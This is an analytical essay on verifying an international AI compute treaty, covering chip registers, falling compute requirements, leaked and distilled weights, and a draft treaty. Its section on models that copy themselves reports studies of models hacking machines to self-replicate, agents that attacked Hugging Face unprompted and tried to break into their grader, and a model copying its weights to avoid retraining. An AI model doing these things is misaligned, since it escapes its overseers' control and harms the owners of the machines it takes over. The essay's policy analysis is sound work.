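A register of AI chips started today would have to include millions already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings.

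Outside researchers produced these results using public sources and concentrating on the largest sites. Governments that could demand sales records, delivery addresses and electricity bills would do much better. Like nuclear inspectors in Iraq, they would still face the problem of undeclared sites. A million untraced chips would be about 30 times as many as the example needs if they were as powerful as H100s and all controlled by the same party, which is very unlikely.

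Unregistered old stock would become less of a problem over time with chips than with fissile material. Plutonium made in the 1960s is still usable in a bomb, but Epoch AI finds that developers typically stop training frontier models on a leading chip about four years after its release. The computing power sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a register of new sales would cover 60 per cent of all computing power sold to date after one year, and 84 per cent after two.

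But old chips keep working after developers lose interest in them, and the unregistered stock would shrink only as a share of the total. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could still perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, however many newer chips inspectors had registered. Whether such a cluster remained dangerous would depend on what a developer could do with 10^26 FLOP by then.

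## Does a dangerous capability keep needing the same amount of compute?

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. By 2030 a developer will almost certainly get a better model out of 10^26 FLOP than anyone can today, so any capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less by then. This is the most serious objection to treating compute like fissile material, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays fixed.

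A simple formula describes the fall:

R(t) = R0 / g^t

R0 is the training compute a capability needs today, and R(t) is the compute it will need t years from now. Better methods divide the requirement by g each year, so if g is 3, each year's requirement is a third of the previous year's.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and g is 3. After four years, the requirement is divided by 3^4, or 81, so the capability needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who would now need 32,000 H100s for 90 days would then need about 400 for the same period. Those chips would draw 0.4 MW, too little to stand out in a satellite image. If the treaty still had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the run would also be legal.

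R0 is uncertain, so the 10^26 here is only a starting point for the arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the draft treaty with a 10^24 FLOP limit, acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

### Measuring the fall

Researchers can't observe g directly, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and models soon outgrow the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute:

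capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. To isolate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability is therefore:

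g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k. The two older Llama families imply g values of about 5 and 4, but the third implies about 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no fall, to 50.

The standard estimate, that the compute needed falls threefold a year, comes from an earlier paper by Ho and others on models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute behind the draft treaty, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. It tracked the least training compute anyone had used to reach each level of test performance. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was roughly 60-fold. MIRI expects a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

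Results for single performance levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. But the critic agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for this kind of progress. The critic and the post's author both expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model's performance to fall roughly 13-fold within a year.

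Catch-up progress is close to what an inspector needs to know, since it shows how soon others can reach an existing capability with less compute. But it includes the help that followers get from the first model, for example by training on its answers. A cheat trying to develop a new capability would not have that help. If an agreement had kept a capability from existing, rates of catch-up progress would probably overstate how fast the compute it requires was falling.

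In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed all the estimates and called the evidence shoddy. His best guess for g is 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. One direct comparison implies a lower g, between 2 and 5. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a standard knowledge test. Ho also finds a g of 10 hard to reconcile with how similar older and newer models are. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain.

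Different studies can report similar numbers for different quantities, so their agreement is not always independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that of three often-quoted rates of 3 or 4, two measure different aspects of training and the third measures the cost of running a model. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of achieving a given test score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, with algorithms responsible for about 3-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate for running models with three for training them. The result is equivalent to a g of about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

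In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained their own models, so they didn't have to guess how much compute other people had used. They took a published model recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. They then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they cut it only 1.57-fold a year.

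The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly rate g | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after four years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han's small-scale experiment | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,300 |
| 2 | Low end of Anson Ho's interval | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 |
| 3 | The standard older estimate | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 400 |
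| 6 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 25 |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess | 10^22 FLOP | 3 |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation | 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, for only 18 days |

The lower rows are hard to believe as forecasts because they depend on a rate measured over a year or two at large scale holding for four years and applying equally to a handful of chips.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

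There is good reason to doubt that second assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

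Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that are worth more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together made up 88 per cent of the gain the team could reconstruct.

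This is mildly reassuring for an inspector. A single value of g would exaggerate how much a few hundred hidden chips gain from progress made on giant clusters, and the compute requirement would fall more slowly as it approached small scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8, which is a g of about 1.9 instead of 2.8. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. Compute also grew as methods improved over this period, so studies may have credited better software with gains that came from larger runs, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns.

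The reassuring evidence comes from very small experiments, though. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. They also ran no experiments on data, which was the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's results. Patel and Han think careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity to spare for unhelpful data. If so, progress in data would favour a small hidden cluster.

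An agreement that limited compute might also slow the improvement in methods. Gundlach and colleagues think the effect could be substantial, since researchers can't recognise some good ideas without testing them at scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less hopeful. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. But Barnett gave every innovation equal weight, and if a few account for most of the progress, the effect of a cap would depend heavily on whether it blocked those few. Negotiators should not count on a compute limit to slow the improvements that would make it less effective, which is why some proposals would also restrict research.

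### Better chips and longer reasoning

Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, though it doesn't change how many operations a capability needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year over the long run. The cost of reaching a fixed capability then falls by a factor of g × 1.5 each year. If g is 3, a run that costs $100 million today (an invented figure) would cost about $240,000 in four years, compared with $1.2 million if chips did not improve.

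A register that converts every chip into H100-equivalents can account for faster chips, as long as it measures their speed at the relevant task, such as running AI agents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A register based on raw operations per second would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

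Developers can also raise a model's capability after training by having it reason for longer. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim explains that a model that used to answer in one second might now take ten. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. If the same were true of a dangerous capability, a training run of 10^25 FLOP could replace one of 10^26, and the developer would need 3,200 H100s instead of 32,000.

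This requires the developer to use more computation per answer. Performance usually improves only with the logarithm of that computation, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. A company with a billion users would need an enormous amount in total, but a secret programme that wanted a few answers to one problem would need far less.

Extra reasoning also makes training compute a poorer guide to which models deserve attention. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 was more capable, but a rule based on training compute would have put GPT-4.5 under closer scrutiny. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception and predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute again.

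As a partial answer, Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that if reasoning becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This would help only if inspectors monitored how models were run as well as how they were trained. Heim expects the line between running and training to blur anyway, since developers already use the output of existing models to train new ones.

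### Lowering the threshold

If the requirement falls, the parties can lower the threshold with it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows the parties to change both numbers later. They could also agree on a timetable in advance:

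threshold after t years = starting threshold / s^t

The parties choose s, the yearly cut in the threshold, and the threshold keeps pace with the requirement only if s equals g. Suppose they set s at 3 and g turns out to be 10. After four years the threshold will have fallen 81-fold and the requirement 10,000-fold. A developer could then use less than 1/120 of the compute the limit allows and still produce the capability it was meant to prevent. If the parties instead cut the threshold too fast, they will end up policing a great deal of harmless work.

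Estimates of g differ so much that a fixed timetable is risky. Regular reviews would be safer, because each could start from tests of what developers can do with runs just below the threshold. But every review would reopen the negotiation. Daley expects governments to argue over when a gain in efficiency has made an agreed threshold obsolete, and expects opponents of the agreement to exploit the uncertainty. He also notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and says that AI would need much shorter cycles of joint testing.

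Lower thresholds also cover more people. At the speed assumed throughout, a single server with eight H100s would pass the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 36 days, so the threshold already covers equipment that a university department might own. The treaty would require all but the smallest groups of AI chips to be moved into monitored data centres, so that verification does not depend on finding every small run. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, the largest group of chips that owners may keep outside those centres has to shrink too.

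### How long the anchor would hold

The best reply to the objection is that the newest capabilities still take enormous amounts of compute. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year over the past decade. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the 4-fold growth continued, the compute of a secret cluster of fixed size would fall by three quarters each year relative to the leaders'. An agreement that only required countries to declare their largest runs could keep giving warning of new capabilities as long as the leaders kept building bigger clusters.

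The reply is weaker for an agreement that caps training. Under a cap, the leaders' runs would stop growing, so a secret cluster would no longer fall behind, and better methods would reduce the compute it needed for each forbidden capability. A dangerous capability also doesn't become harmless just because someone else has a better one. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Heim hoped that governments and large companies would be able to defend against whatever people could train at home, because their own models would remain far ahead. That is plausible for software flaws, which a defender with a better model can find and fix first, but less plausible for a biological weapon, because a better model may not help in time.

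Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. To estimate when that might happen, assume that a good home graphics card has a quarter of an H100's useful speed today, that cards at the same price get 1.5 times faster each year, and that the owner is willing to train for 90 days. The requirement then has to fall far enough to close a 128,000-fold gap:

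years until a home computer is enough = log(128,000) / log(1.5 × g)

The table also gives the time until 1,000 H100s, too few for satellites to pick out, would be enough.

| Yearly rate g | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough | Years until one home computer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 7.7 | 14 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3 |

At the standard older rate of 3, home computers would catch up in about 2034, near the early end of the decade or two that Wiblin and Harris suggested in 2023. The home-computer column is probably too pessimistic, particularly at the higher rates, since a single card has little memory and many improvements in method seem to help less at small scale. The middle column matters more for an agreement, because once 1,000 chips are enough, inspectors have to rely almost entirely on chip registers, informers and intelligence.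 A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would reach that point in one and a half to five years at rates between 2 and 10. A capability that needs ten times as much would take about two years longer at a rate of 3, and one year longer at a rate of 10.

These times are short compared with the time still needed to develop verification. Harack and colleagues thought that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the run that now takes 32,000 H100s would take about 130 after five years. The first agreement would therefore have to use existing methods, such as counting chips and visiting large sites, or cover only capabilities that need far more than 10^26 FLOP.

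The rate could also rise if AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli modelled whether automated research could keep speeding up without additional computing hardware. It did in 49 per cent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving now. If research accelerated like this, every time in the table would be too long.

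Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished, but he does not regard compute as a permanent proxy for capability. Heim likewise argued in 2023 that controlling compute would give governments time, and that they would need to use it to prepare for when many more people could train such models.

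## Do copyable weights and spreading know-how make AI like a biological agent?

Anyone who can get hold of an existing dangerous model doesn't need to train one, and counting chips can't show where the finished weights went. One stolen file is enough to start using a model, much as one stolen vial of anthrax is enough to start a stockpile.

### Copying a trillion weights

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model that came out on 1 December 2026, has about that many. The file holds 10^12 bytes (one terabyte), or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is unremarkable for a data centre:

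transfer time = 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

Downloading the model's weights over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, and a drive that fits in a shirt pocket can hold the file. If everyone who had the file passed it to one more person every 13 minutes, 20 doublings would turn one copy into a million in under four and a half hours. A bacterial population that doubles every hour needs 20 hours to grow as much.

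The size of the weights file gives its owner some protection. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights to 10 megabits a second, stealing them takes nine days, which improves the chance that security staff will notice. The limit does not prevent leaks by people who are allowed to have a copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies stayed in circulation. Lennart Heim, interviewed in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), thought hackers could usually get into even the best-secured companies.

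A public release is as permanent as a leak. The developer can close its download page, but a downloaded model runs without contacting the developer. To confirm that a country had deleted a forbidden model, an inspector would have to search every drive in the country, and the file might be encrypted, split into pieces or already abroad. Software can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash.

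Health officials have the same difficulty with smallpox, which no longer circulates. The World Health Organization authorises only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the virus, and it inspects both. In 2014 scientists clearing out a cold-storage room on a US government campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus that were decades old. Inspecting the two authorised laboratories could not have revealed them. Similarly, inspectors could check how well a developer guards its declared copies of unreleased frontier weights, which is worth doing, but they couldn't certify that there are no other copies.

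### How far open-weight models trail

Thieves will not need to steal most of the dangerous model weights if companies publish something nearly as good soon afterwards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay for each major open-weight release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind. Several earlier open flagships, going back to 2024, were two to six months behind at launch.

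Other measures give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay on cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves more weight, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the delay behind the most capable existing model could be longer still.

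A capability that first appears in a commercial product has therefore become downloadable within two to ten months. The cybersecurity figure is the most relevant to a treaty because it measures something governments fear. But half a year is still little time to notice a new danger, agree that it is one and act.

But the delay depends on companies' decisions, which is where the comparison with germs is weakest. A virus spreads without anyone's permission, whereas an open-weight model of this size spreads after an identifiable company spends a great deal to train it and chooses to publish it. A government could forbid publication. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

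According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, companies often profit from making their models widely available, which is a reason to expect such bans to be unpopular. The commentary adds that open models could complicate chip counting. If open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most business and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and inspectors would have fewer large sites to watch.

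### Capability without the file

A rival can also copy much of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it by sending many questions through ordinary customer accounts and training its own model on the answers.

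Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy legitimate customer might have. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September 2026 by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six firms of making distillation the core of their development strategy. It says this significantly shortened their timelines and reduced what they spent on training.

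Anthropic competes with these firms, and the agencies serve a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so neither is disinterested. Still, the practice is well understood and the reported scale is plausible. If followers depend heavily on the leaders' answers, the delays above would grow once the leaders stopped selling access to their newest models, though nobody has measured by how much.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, gets around any safeguard that relies on detecting a large file leaving a building, because the original model's weights never leave. The developer still needs chips to train the new model, though, and monitoring under a treaty could detect a large enough training run whatever data it used.

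Methods spread less visibly than weights. In the interview with Welch and Schneider, Heim says a developer can keep an algorithm secret, describe it in a paper without the code, or release the code itself. Many of the basic tools of machine learning are already public. Researchers also take what they know to their next job. All eight Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 later left the company, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. An inspector can't inventory what an engineer remembers, just as inspectors in Iraq could not have inventoried what its microbiologists knew.

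### Models that copy themselves

Researchers have begun testing whether AI models can spread themselves, which makes the comparison with germs more literal. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke this task into parts, such as obtaining computing resources, getting weights out of a protected system, and keeping a copy running. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the parts but did not yet pose a credible threat of completing the whole task.

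A year later, some models could complete the whole process under easy conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models were told to break into a computer, install a working copy of a model there and start it. Each target computer had one simple weakness and no defences. One open-weight model with 27 billion weights, small enough to run on a single AI chip, copied itself in 33 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate trial, it spread through a chain of machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. The Claude models installed another developer's open weights because they have no access to their own.

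In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading program guided by an open-weight model on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. In 15 one-week runs, it spread to an average of about 20 machines. Most of the captured machines could not run the model themselves and had to send their questions to captured machines with suitable chips.

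Anthropic published similar tests in October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and stronger models could complete every step in simplified tests. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, says that GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines on a closed network in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth. It installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, rather than a copy of itself. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

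All these models were following instructions. There is less evidence on whether a model would try to spread without being told to. Air and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which saw the success rate in its replication tests rise from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite experiments that provoked attempts. In one, an older Claude model copied out what it took to be its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

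In the most serious incident of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, though nobody had given them that target. Amodei describes the agents as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group and trying to break into the system that graded them. This was not self-replication either, but it shows that agents can attack outside computers unprompted, which would be one step in an uncontrolled spread.

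Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think such models could soon spread across household devices, doubling in number every few days. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Zhou and Freeman's performance forecast extends a measured trend by a few months. Amodei's forecast is much less certain because it depends on how fast capabilities grow, whether the agents are misaligned in the same way, and how well defenders respond. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

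Self-replication matters less to an inspector than it might seem, because people can already copy files easily. But it could lead to copies running on hardware whose owners never agreed to run them and so never declared them. Those owners would have some chance of noticing. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual chip use among the signs, though they warn that both are routine in AI companies. Heim observes that a thief who hijacks a data centre to train a model ties up all its chips, so the owner can't use them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory is probably that there are few machines with suitable chips that a model could find and break into.

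### A file needs chips

A running model has to keep its weights in fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so for the trillion-weight example:

chips per running copy = 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 12.5, so at least 13

The model also needs some memory for the work in progress. Newer chips hold more, and developers can compress each weight to half a byte with some loss of quality, so the number of chips per running copy could fall to a handful, though not to zero. A million copies of the file would fit on a million disks, but running them all at once would take about 13 million H100s, roughly two-thirds as many chips as the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Bacteria don't have this limit, because they build their own machinery from sugar and broth.

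Cheap hardware can do the work of AI chips, but only very slowly. Wallstreetcn describes how Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Two million such devices, about as many as one real criminal network controlled at its peak, would supply roughly the computing power of 40 H100s. Such a network would be hard to shut down because it has no centre, but it would have only about as much computing power as the chips needed to run three copies of the trillion-weight model.

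Unlike biological agents, AI models need computing hardware to run, but this helps inspectors less than the hardware needed for training does. Thirteen H100s draw about 13 kilowatts and would fit in two ordinary server cabinets, while the training run of 10^26 FLOP needed 32,000. Hardware limits how many copies can run in total, but it does not expose someone running a single copy.

The other large difference is that copies of a model don't evolve on their own. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copies of a weight file are exact, so a model that spreads this way multiplies without the variation that natural selection needs. To see what evolution would take, Hintze built tiny language models that wrote out a program for training their successors. In one line of descent, 14 or 15 of every 20 copies of that program were exact, and every error in the rest was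 fatal. Some later populations adapted to a simple task. When models instead altered copies of their own weights, the populations collapsed, stopped changing, or improved slightly and then stalled.

Hintze also had a real language model, one of the smallest available, teach a successor from scratch. This took billions of tokens and days of chip time, and transferred only part of the model's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution, though very small ones could be bred with little compute for narrow purposes such as exploiting a security flaw. A model could also copy its weights and then retrain the copy on data that changes from one generation to the next, but this route remains untested.

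For now, people create the variation among AI models by fine-tuning open models for new uses, sometimes to strip out the safeguards. The resulting models compete for users. Hintze adds that a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect because it needs so much computing power. That seems right for a model spreading across thousands of other people's machines, but too optimistic for a single copy in a private server room.

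### Skills that nobody wrote down

Although germs are easy to grow, much of the work of making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to make such weapons, but the anthrax it sprayed from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. Even the Soviet Union struggled to move this work to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It sent experienced staff along with the written procedures, and the plant still took several years to produce an anthrax weapon. Inspectors can't count tacit knowledge, but the need for it has kept the number of successful programmes small.

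AI know-how is easier to write down because much of it is code, and code that works on one machine usually works on similar machines. The program that Hintze's tiny models passed on, which an AI coding agent had written, was 1,791 bytes long, less than a printed page. It contained the full design of a small language model and the instructions for training it, though the trained model could only repeat the program.

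Getting software to run on unfamiliar equipment is the part of computing most like laboratory craft, and AI models are learning to do it. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion weights got another model working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Wallstreetcn reports that when agents left the next generation written notes on what had gone wrong, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. The agents could pass on in a text file the sort of practical experience that biologists find so hard to share.

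Training a frontier model still takes skills that outsiders lack. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so people who download the weights don't learn how to build the next model. Engineers also learn from failed runs on clusters that very few people have used. The delays of two to ten months suggest that lacking this knowledge does not hold a well-funded laboratory back for long. But those laboratories already have expert staff and thousands of chips, and perhaps answers from the leaders' models to learn from, so their speed is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare.

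The need for tacit knowledge therefore slows new AI developers somewhat, but it hardly slows someone who has obtained a finished model. Someone who steals model weights can run them with a rack of chips and some free software and ask the model for help with the rest, while someone who steals a vial of anthrax still has to learn how to grow, dry and spread it.

### Where inspectors would be as helpless as in biology

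A promise not to possess certain weights would be about as hard to verify as a promise not to possess anthrax. Inspectors would learn little from the amount on hand, because a laboratory can delete every declared copy before a visit and restore one from a backup afterwards, much as a germ weapons programme can regrow its stock from a seed culture. For both weights and anthrax, the knowledge is also in people's heads, and the forbidden item may have lawful uses.

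AI depends on chips, which are scarce enough for inspectors to track, while biology has no comparable input. Very few companies can make chips, and unlike the growth medium in Iraq, they are not used up when someone runs a model. Tracking them helps more with large violations than with small ones. A thousand running copies of the trillion-weight model would need about 13,000 H100s and 13 megawatts, enough for the cooling equipment to show in satellite images. Ten copies would need 130 chips, which would give an inspector little more to go on than a secret germ laboratory would.

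## What kind of agreement does each view recommend?

If AI resembles fissile material, an agreement should limit training and track the chips that training needs. If it resembles a biological agent, inspectors will have little to count, and an agreement should instead set rules for what states do with AI and help them handle accidents and attacks.

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI turned the first idea into a full legal text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, and they think the halt might have to last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

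### A treaty built on chips

The draft's main limits are numerical.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it, using listed methods only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
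| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Keeping chips equal to 16 H100s or fewer | Allowed anywhere |
| Keeping a larger group of chips | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

A developer in the middle band would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. So an American university might need approval from Chinese inspectors for a fairly modest project.

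Governments would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips to a declared site and give a new technical body a register of their types, locations and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Many come from Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

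Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models while inspectors checked the work. Where the checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This default is cautious but could be very expensive, because the tools for checking workloads are still immature. One proposed safeguard is to connect chips with slow cables, which are fast enough for running a model but not for ordinary training. Training methods such as DiLoCo weaken that safeguard because they need much less communication between chips.

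The United States and China would run the system through a council in which each had a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would also approve inspections of suspicious sites. If the veto applied to inspections of the two countries themselves, each could block its own, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block an investigation of biological weapons. Each country's intelligence services would still watch the other.

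The 16-chip limit would be the hardest rule to enforce. The proposal sets it at 16 because that many H100s, used efficiently, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. According to the proposal, intelligence services would probably find sites with 10,000 H100s and might or might not find sites with 1,000, while groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Finding sites too small for satellites to pick out would depend largely on each government's own police and sales records. That works if a company is hiding chips from its government, but not if the government is hiding them.

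### Restricting research

The proposed agreement would also restrict research, because better methods would undo the limits on chips. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to fewer than two chips after two years and less than one after three to hold back the same capability.

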